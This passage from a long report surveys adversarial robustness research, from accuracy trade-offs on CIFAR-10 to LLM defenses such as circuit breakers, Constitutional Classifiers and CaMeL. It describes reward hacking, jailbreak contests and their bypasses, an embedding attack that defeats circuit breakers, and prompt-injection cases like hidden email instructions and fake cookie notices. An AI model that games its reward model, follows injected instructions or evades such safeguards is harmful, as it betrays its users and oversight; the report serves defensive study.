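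The first weight is now closer to its true value, and the second is further from its true value. The learner's average squared error on ordinary data therefore rises if the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's. More examples would correct the mistake. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that on CIFAR-10 the accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank as the training set grew, and they suggest that the loss might vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the loss appeared only once the training set was fairly large, so the effect of data seems to depend on the task and the type of attack.

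Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that unlabeled images work almost as well as labeled ones, which are expensive. They trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labeled images in CIFAR-10, used it to guess labels for 500,000 more, and then applied TRADES to the combined set. Clean accuracy reached 89.7% and robust accuracy 62.5%, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. The extra data improved both numbers but did not remove the trade-off, since a network trained on the same images without any defense had a clean accuracy of 96.4% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this procedure, called robust self-training, removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise, a much simpler setting than image recognition.

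### The limits of scale

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in the six years to 2023, largely because of bigger networks and more data. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) estimated how long this could continue and found that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

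A few months later, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated images, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size, amount of data and image quality. They used the formulas to design a network with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a record at the time. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power.

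To find out why, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their network. If we assume they would also have correctly classified the 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because neither the people nor GPT-4 could reliably recognize the original class. Some of these images had become clear pictures of something else. Three colleagues are a small sample, but the result weakens an assumption behind the more optimistic theories, because attacks of the usual size sometimes change the correct answer. Raghunathan and colleagues treat people as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, and Yang and colleagues assume in their theorem that a small change never alters the correct answer.

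Invalid images explain only part of the shortfall. When they are excluded, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, compared with 96.46% for humans. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing the original gap by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best network, so they conclude that progress requires better methods.

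### The leaderboard in 2025 and 2026

The network from Bartoldson and colleagues still ranks first in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. A later entry, MeanSparse, appeared to beat it with a robust accuracy of 75.28%, until a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy. They replaced the usual type of image network with a vision transformer, which adapts the architecture of language models to images, and trained it largely on generated images. In a smaller version, replacing most of the original photographs with a much larger set of generated images raised clean accuracy from 77% to 94% and robust accuracy from 57% to 74%. This fits the view that a shortage of data causes much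 of the accuracy loss.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The table uses the leaderboard's measurements where they exist, and some are lower than the original papers reported. It also understates the trade-off, because the undefended network in the first row is old and was trained on much less data than the last network, which is more accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust models on RobustBench with better undefended ones. The best undefended classifier for CIFAR-10 reaches 99.50%, and the ten most robust models in the main CIFAR-10 category trail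 it by an average of 5.85 points. Bunzel also compared robust models with undefended ones of the same design, where published figures allowed an exact match. The robust models were on average about 4 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the images and the type of attack.

Robustness reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 75.22%, compared with 96.08% for the best ordinary classifier, and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. Whether the trade-off is inherent remains an open theoretical question. Bunzel's review cites both the argument that it is and later work claiming that better training can reconcile accuracy and robustness.

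### What the loss means for spillover and sales

A method that lowers clean accuracy has little technical spillover, because a laboratory that only wants a more capable model has no reason to copy it. Such a method may still help elsewhere, and adversarial training does improve accuracy in some settings, such as when training data are scarce. But for standard image classifiers with plenty of data, the evidence supports Hendrycks's claim that these defenses do not advance general capabilities.

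The effect on sales is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car mostly meets ordinary street signs and rarely meets altered ones, so its designer may prefer the more accurate classifier to the robust one. Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a loss of 2 points of accuracy in exchange for robustness, while a loss of 10 points could make the model unusable.

Whether a defense is worth its loss of accuracy depends on how often the model is attacked. Suppose the defense lowers clean accuracy by c points and raises robust accuracy by g points, and all mistakes are equally harmful. The defended model then makes fewer mistakes overall if more than c/(c + g) of its inputs come from attackers. For the defense from Mądry and colleagues, measured against the ordinary network in the table, that share is about 15%. For the network from Bartoldson and colleagues, it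 is about 1.5%, or 7% if the alternative is an ordinary classifier with 99.50% clean accuracy that fails under every attack.

Few street signs are altered often enough to make a robust classifier worth buying, but a website that screens uploads for banned images may face users who disguise them every day. Such a website might buy a robust classifier even though it makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Mistakes under attack can also do more harm than ordinary ones, because the attacker chooses which mistakes to cause, so a defense can be worth buying even when attacks are rarer. As robust models lose less accuracy, they attract more potential buyers, even while the best of them remain less accurate than undefended models on ordinary pictures.

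## When adversarial training improves general performance

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, but several research teams have modified it to improve performance on those inputs. These gains may be examples of technical spillover. To judge them, it helps to know whether the improved model also resisted attacks, and whether ordinary regularization would have worked as well. Regularization is any measure, such as dropout, that keeps a model from memorizing its training examples.

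### Attacked images as extra training data

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Tan and colleagues wanted to use altered images as extra training examples, not as a defense. They suspected that the usual loss of accuracy came from batch normalization, a component that rescales the numbers passing through a network according to their average and spread in the current batch of images. Altered images have different averages from ordinary ones, so statistics computed on a mixture fit neither kind well.

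The AdvProp method gives the network two sets of normalization layers, one for ordinary images and one for altered images. For each batch, the program attacks the network to produce altered copies, passes both versions through the network using their own normalization layers, and updates the shared parameters using the sum of the two losses. After training, the developer discards the layers for altered images.

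AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then a leading classifier, from 84.5% to 85.2%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but difficult photographs, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. Smaller networks gained less. With ResNets, an older design, conventional adversarial training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. EfficientNet-B7 still reached 85.1% without the separate layers. Xie and colleagues attribute this to a stronger network and to much weaker attacks than earlier researchers had used.

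The gain looks a lot like an effect of regularization. Xie and colleagues call AdvProp a form of data augmentation, and they compared it with AutoAugment, which trains on rotated, sheared and otherwise distorted images. EfficientNet-B7 started at 84.0% accuracy. AutoAugment added 0.5 points, AdvProp added 0.9, and the two together added 1.2. On the smallest network, AutoAugment did slightly better than AdvProp. Xie and colleagues did not report accuracy under attack for any of these networks, and there is little reason to assume it was high, since the finished network keeps only the normalization layers for ordinary images.

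AdvProp also significantly increases the computation needed for training, according to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which proposes a version that needs less. The paper reports that AdvProp reached only 66.8% when it was cut to 15 passes through the data to stay within an ordinary computing budget. A laboratory would have to compare AdvProp with other uses of the same computing power.

### Robust features on new tasks

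Developers often use transfer learning, training a classifier on ImageNet and then adapting it to a task for which they have fewer images, such as telling aircraft models apart. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on 12 such tasks. In the form of transfer that needs less compute, they kept the network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its internal features. The robust networks had higher average accuracy on all 12 tasks, with 95.50% against 81.29% on CIFAR-10 and 44.24% against 38.52% on aircraft. When they retrained the whole network instead, most of the advantage disappeared. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 98.70% against 97.72%, and the aircraft results were practically equal.

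Salman and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have established, that adversarial training gives a network more useful features by making it less sensitive to changes that people also ignore. More robustness did not always help. The best starting networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had been trained against fairly large changes, but for most other tasks the best had been trained against changes about a tenth as large. The comparisons measure accuracy on ordinary images, so they don't show how much robustness survived the adaptation.

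This result complicates the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, which relies on ImageNet accuracy. Salman and colleagues found that this accuracy predicts performance on other visual tasks among networks of equal robustness, but not when robustness varies. One robust network scored 66.12% on ImageNet and 98.67% on CIFAR-10 after retraining, while an ordinary network of another design scored 77.32% and 97.47%. A researcher who checked only ImageNet would have recorded a loss of capability and missed the gain after retraining.

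### Small changes to word embeddings

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, but language models convert each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, which a training program can alter slightly. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) changed the embeddings in several small steps, each in the direction that most increased the model's error. At each step they also calculated a correction to the model's parameters, and at the end they applied the average of these corrections.

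The method improved scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It raised the overall score of BERT-base, a small language model from Google, from 78.3 to 79.4. The score of the larger RoBERTa model rose from 88.5 to 88.8, using a group of seven models for each task.

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness by searching for the largest rise in error that a small change to the embeddings could cause. FreeLB reduced this worst-case rise on all three tasks they checked, but the reduction did not closely track the scores. Adversarial training evidently doesn't always improve performance and robustness together. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the standard method from Mądry and colleagues raised the score from 69.91 to 70.84 but made the worst-case rise about 20 times larger. On a test of recognizing paraphrases, FreeLB cut the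 worst-case rise by about two-thirds, but the score fell by half a point.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues applied the same idea to pretraining in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020). Their method, ALUM, penalizes the model when a small change to the embeddings changes its output, much like the second term in TRADES. Each adversarial step takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, so they also trained an ordinary BERT model for the same total time. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, standard BERT scored 88.5, BERT with longer training 89.6 and BERT with ALUM 90.8. Nearly half of the gain came from the additional computing time. For RoBERTa, further ordinary pretraining hardly helped on a test of logical inference, while ALUM added 0.7 points.

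Liu and colleagues also report large robustness gains. RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, rose from 49.7% to 57.0%. But the test used fixed questions rather than attacks on the new model, and a model that understood English better would also answer more of them correctly.

### When random noise works better

If gains like these come from regularization, the worst-case search might be unnecessary. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to embeddings while training models to follow instructions. They drew each number in the noise evenly from between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by

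α/√(Ld),

where L is the number of word pieces in the example, d is the length of each embedding, and α sets the strength, usually between 5 and 15. They borrowed this scaling rule from FreeLB and related work.

On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 won 29.79% of comparisons after ordinary training and 64.69% after training with random noise. Across four sets of training data, the average win rate rose from 57.71% to 72.80%. In a direct comparison on another model, ordinary training scored 62.30%, FreeLB 63.48% and random noise 67.45%. This is good evidence that the adversarial part of FreeLB contributed little to conversational quality, although random noise had not improved image classifiers in earlier experiments.

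The improvement is also narrow. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed flat, while answers became much longer, and judges tend to prefer long answers. Jain and colleagues therefore forced an ordinary model to write equally long answers, which raised its score from 32.36% to 38.58%. Asking the model for long, comprehensive answers raised its score to 48.01%, still well below the 61.99% of the model trained with noise. Jain and colleagues think the noise keeps a model from copying the exact wording of its training examples, so it draws more on its pretraining, but they say they have no conclusive explanation. They also did not rigorously test whether the model became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

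NEFTune descends from adversarial training but isn't a defense, so whether it counts as spillover depends on how one defines the term. An audit of FreeLB alone would have missed it. The noise NEFTune adds to embeddings is also too weak to resemble a real attack on text. At the strengths used, none of the altered embeddings in a sample of 5,200 training examples ended up closer to a different word than to the original, whereas an attacker who edits a message has to replace whole words or pieces of words.

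Employees of Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped develop several of the methods in this section, but it doesn't follow that any leading developer uses them in its main models. The experiments with FreeLB, ALUM and NEFTune used models far smaller and less thoroughly trained than those of 2026, and a regularizer that helps a small model with little training data may not help a large one.

### Reward models that are harder to fool

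Robustness matters more directly for reward models, which score a language model's answers during RLHF. The language model may find bad answers that score well, which researchers call reward hacking. Hendrycks and Mazeika's risk sheet describes this danger.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking model to find such answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, the attacker's reward is

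R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y),

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is usually greater than 1. The attacker collects this reward only if R₁ is above the average for normal answers to that prompt. It therefore looks for answers that the first model likes and the second strongly dislikes. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three of the best reward models available, which gave high scores to some answers with no punctuation and others with random text in the middle.

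Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad answers, retrained the reward model and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. RLHF with the retrained reward models could run for three times as many steps without reward hacking and produced better language models.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) extended this work to the models that rank search results in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Because all of these models assign scores to text, a successful attack is easy to define without judging whether the content is harmful. For example, an attack succeeds if a rejected answer outscores the preferred one. They found that training against a single kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Training against a combination of character edits, word swaps,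 altered embeddings and inserted sentences gave stronger protection and also improved ordinary performance. In RLHF, their hardened reward models reduced reward hacking and led to better-aligned language models.

With reward models, the robustness itself seems to produce the gain, which makes them the best case for technical spillover. Spillover and safety are hard to separate here, because a language model that exploits flaws in its reward model is both less useful and less safe. The effect is limited to training that relies on a learned judge. A developer who trains a model on arithmetic problems can check the answers with a simple program instead of a reward model.

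Adversarial training against jailbreaks has so far shown less spillover into general performance. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which an attacker and a defender learn by competing. It improved safety by 17.33% more than training against a fixed attacker did, with minimal loss of general capability.

### How closely robustness scores follow capability

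Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues later asked more broadly, in *Safetywashing* (2024), whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety.

They began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. Statisticians call this the first principal component. A model's capability score is

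capability score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂,

where each b is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by safety, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

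where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 4, then Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and exactly opposite rankings give −100%.

For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability. In every case a higher safety score means more resistance to attack.

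| Robustness test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI | Questions written to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | GLUE questions with typos, paraphrases and distractions | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | GLUE questions with stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote and shared | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined | −42.8% |
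| GCG | Text that a program optimized to defeat refusals | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Difficult but unaltered photographs | 97.9% |
| PGD | Photographs altered to fool the classifier | −41.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. ANLI is therefore now practically a capability benchmark, which weakens the evidence that ALUM made models robust. HellaSwag, which Liu and colleagues also used to test robustness, is one of the 12 benchmarks in the capability score. Changing the wording of GLUE questions also made little difference to the correlation, which was 61.7% for the original questions.

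The negative figures mean that more capable chat models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. Part of the reason may be that a weak model can fail to produce anything harmful even when it doesn't refuse. The −41.8% for PGD comes instead from 63 classifiers, all of which had undergone adversarial training. Among these, the more accurate classifiers tended to be less robust, in line with the trade-off described earlier.

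None of these correlations measures technical spillover, which is the change that a method causes in one model. They compare different models, which vary in size, training data and developer. Suppose a new defense made all 26 chat models harder to jailbreak and better at mathematics, without changing their order on either measure. The correlation of −31.4% would stay the same because it depends only on rank, even though the defense had a large capability externality. Conversely, a researcher could raise one model's ANLI score with a method that improved nothing else.

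Ren and colleagues illustrate this difference with the Brier score, which measures the gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. When researchers compare two ways of adjusting the same model's confidence, the score can show which one brings the probabilities closer to the outcomes. Across chat models, however, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%, so it mostly reflects which model answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues still want benchmarks that have low correlations with accuracy, because they doubt that researchers will consistently test methods on a fixed model. Once a safety score becomes popular, the easiest way to raise it may be to train a bigger model.

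### Verbal arguments about robustness

*Safetywashing* also lists three arguments for working on adversarial robustness and three against, all of which Hendrycks wrote and labeled dubious. He wanted to show that plausible reasoning can support either side.

He gives three arguments for the work. First, he compares attacks to poisons and argues that fixing a model's rare failures need not improve its usual performance, just as making a person resistant to a toxin does not make them more intelligent. Second, he expects the problem to persist, since attackers improve along with defenders and even people fall for optical illusions. His third argument, also made in the risk sheet, concerns AI systems that exploit a weak judge, and the experiments on reward models already show a mild form of this.

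The first argument on the other side is that robustness is the same thing as general capability. On this view, self-driving cars are not widespread because they are not robust enough, and a robust model must have learned better representations of the world. The transfer experiments of Salman and colleagues give some support to the claim about representations. The claim about self-driving cars is Christiano's point about unreliability, and concerns the deployment effect. Another argument is that misuse is a distraction, because nobody knows how to control human-level AI and it would kill everyone no matter who built it. Someone who accepts this would give no weight to the misuse that defenses prevent. The remaining argument is that a superintelligent model would not fall for trivial tricks, which experiments could at least partly test.

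### Whether larger models are more robust

Much of the research on defenses would be unnecessary if more capable models were automatically more robust. FAR.AI's article *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* reports tests on Pythia, a family of open-weight models of different sizes trained on the same data. The researchers trained the models to sort text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email, then attacked them by adding a few word pieces to the end of each text.

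Without a defense, larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak. Random differences between training runs could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Gleave's (2024) talk on the same line of research, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, covers models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, the attack success rate fell from around 90% to 10% across that range, which he considered a small improvement for a model nearly a thousand times larger.

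Adversarial training produced a much clearer pattern. The FAR.AI team started with 2,000 ordinary examples and added 200 attacked ones in each round. Larger models learned in fewer rounds and ended up more robust. On movie reviews, the success rate of a stronger version of the training attack leveled off at about 50% for the smaller models and fell below 20% for the larger ones. Only the larger models showed clear protection against a different attack method. So capability may help a developer who trains for robustness much more than one who just builds a bigger model.

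Gleave reports that doubling the computing power used for adversarial training doubled the amount an attacker needed for the same success rate, but the defender still used orders of magnitude more in total. A large company can afford that better than a nonprofit, and he recommended that leading developers try adversarial training.

These are small models doing simple sorting tasks, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. The positive trend with size also conflicts with the negative correlations that *Safetywashing* found for jailbreaks, although its chat models came from different developers and faced different attacks. Gleave expected the kind of attack to matter. He thought enough adversarial training should eliminate attacks that add odd text to the end of a message, but jailbreaks that persuade a model to play a character might work better on more capable models.

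## What defenses for language models stop and what they cost

Larger models are not reliably harder to jailbreak, so developers have to build defenses deliberately. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapt to a particular defense have broken many of the published ones, so a defense's success rate holds only for the attacks it was tested against. Defenses also use extra computation, reduce ordinary performance, and cause the system to refuse some harmless requests.

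### Refusal training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied refusal training to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. Their main test model, s1.1-32B, was made from an ordinary chat model that gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful test questions. Training on worked solutions to hard problems turned the chat model into a reasoning model but raised the share of harmful answers to 60.4%.

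Huang and colleagues then trained the model with five passes through a set of 1,000 harmful questions. Harmful answers fell to 0.8% when each example had a short, fixed line of thought and an immediate refusal, but only to 30.8% when the examples contained long reasoning before the refusal. Training on the short version took ten minutes on eight advanced chips.

The test questions contained no jailbreaks, so these figures are weak evidence of what would happen with a determined attacker. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which automatically generated jailbreaks worked every time on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that its developer had safety-trained.

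### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to interrupt the harmful answer itself, whatever attack had set it off. Hendrycks was a member of the team. As a model writes, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, its internal representations. The method trains a new version of the model on harmful answers and on ordinary conversations, and minimizes

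c₁ × max(0, cos(r, r′)) + c₂ × ‖s − s′‖.

Here r is the original model's representation of a harmful text and r′ is the new model's. The cosine is 1 if these two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, so the first term pushes r′ away from anything the model could use to continue the harmful answer. In the second term, s and s′ are the two models' representations of an ordinary text, and the penalty grows with the distance between them. During training, the weight c₁ falls by half while c₂ rises from zero to the same final value. If a jailbreak gets the finished model to begin a harmful answer, the model should drift into nonsense or a refusal.

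Zou and colleagues tested the open-weight model Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers, under nine kinds of attack and with no attack. Circuit breakers reduced the average share of harmful requests that it fulfilled from 38.1% to 3.8%. Its score for conversation fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its average on a set of standard benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 68.3. Adversarial training looked much worse in their comparison. Another model, Mistral-7B, fulfilled 31.7% of harmful requests and scored 6.00 for conversation after adversarial training, compared with 9.8% and 7.53 with circuit breakers.

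The team also built a variant, Cygnet, that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. It scored higher than the original Llama model on both measures of ability. The gain could be technical spillover, but the comparison doesn't show which technique produced it.

A month later, Schwinn (2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*) changed a few details of an attack that alters a model's embeddings, and the attack succeeded against the circuit-breaker models every time. Only someone running the model on their own machine can use this attack, and Schwinn concedes that the result may not apply to attacks typed into a chat window. Still, it suggests that the original tests overestimated the defense.

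### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, put its main defense around the model instead of inside it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

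A model with no refusal training then wrote requests and answers for every category on the list. Other programs translated them, paraphrased them, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generated new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Sharma and colleagues added harmless requests from contractors to also teach the classifiers what to allow. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training data.

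One classifier screens requests, and another screens each answer while the main model is writing it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users therefore don't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked. Because text already sent can't be withdrawn and a stopped answer can't be resumed, the later stages of training use the highest estimate so far instead of the current one.

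To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, though the figure could be as low as 3,200. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best tester answered six across all attempts.

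Willison was disappointed that the contest asked for a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a gap in the protection. Jailbreaks in nine reports got answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that a non-expert building a weapon needs reliable answers to nearly every question. They also found that the best reports scored well mostly by exploiting the grading, either by asking milder questions or by getting very long answers that happened to earn points.

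On a sample of the testers' prompts, refusal training alone lowered the attack success rate only slightly, from about 16% against a model with no safety training to 14%. Adding the classifier on requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding the one on answers cut it to 0.5%.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a commercial product. The team rebuilt it with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rebuilt system cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, which was not statistically significant. Running the model with it took 23.7% more computation.

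The thousands of hours of testing often cited with these figures were spent attacking the prototype, not the version the figures describe. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged participants to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The model withstood their attacks for five days, but by the end four of the 339 participants had answers to all eight questions, one of whom had used a universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not fix weaknesses during the week. In *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mrinank Sharma, who led the research, describes the aim as making a jailbreak so laborious that most people give up.

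### The cost in computation

A 23.7% increase in computation is a large expense for a company that serves millions of people, nearly all of them harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs far less computation. Attackers had got past the older type of system by scattering a harmful request among harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer. Each classifier checked only one side of the conversation and could miss the connection between the two. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This first step increased the computation needed for the safeguards by half.

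They then split the screening into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers the second check, so the first classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while writing:

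p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of the model's internal activations, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Such a probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Running even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many. On live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, which averages the probe's score with that of an external classifier. The combination works better than either the probe or the classifier alone because they tend to miss different attacks.

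| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost, older type = 100 | High-risk jailbreaks found | Live traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers (older type) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

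Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction in computation compared with the exchange classifier. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the older type of classifier. Anthropic estimates that the defense adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, so computation is almost no longer a reason to go without it.

The gain in strength is less certain. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the normal detail. These counts are small, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but experts outside the bounty program found some for the earlier two-stage version, after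 substantial effort and with automated tools.

Attackers who get past the classifiers may also get worse answers, because jailbreaks can reduce the model's ability. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks of the kind that had worked, its score fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The gap between those two scores suggests that a better jailbreak could preserve more of the model's ability.

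### Keeping a stranger's text from directing an agent

A classifier for weapons questions would not protect the retailer's mailbox, because an instruction to forward some emails is not forbidden content. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares today's language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. It proposes training a model to rank instructions by source and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the original work trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts among three levels. The 2026 paper extends the scheme to five levels and accounts for how serious each violation is.

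Such training improves a model's behavior but can't guarantee it. CaMeL (2025) instead keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how the design works and traces it to Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models.

Suppose an employee asks the retailer's assistant to summarize the morning's mail. A privileged model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the mail, passes it to a quarantined model to summarize, and displays the result. The quarantined model reads the emails but cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a step that would break a rule, such as sending customer records to an outside address. The hidden instruction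 to forward messages reaches only the quarantined model. It might corrupt the summary, but the program has no step that sends mail, and the text of an email cannot add one.

The guarantee covers which steps the program can contain, but an attacker may still influence which of them the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents' programs include branches such as "if a cookie notice appears, close it". A website can display a fake notice, and the agent then follows a legitimate branch of its program to a malicious link.

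The protection also weakens when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each agent in a group with CaMeL, then had one agent pass text from a database to another as part of an instruction. The receiving agent treated the text as its user's and followed the attack hidden in it. In a benchmark with 949 attack cases for each of five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in every agent. The rate fell to zero when the researchers also separated instructions from data in the messages between agents.

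Without a defense, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, which left little room for improvement. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show the models are immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. CaMeL clearly helped GPT-4.1, against which 36.1% of attacks had succeeded without a defense.

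### Lost reasoning and unfinished tasks

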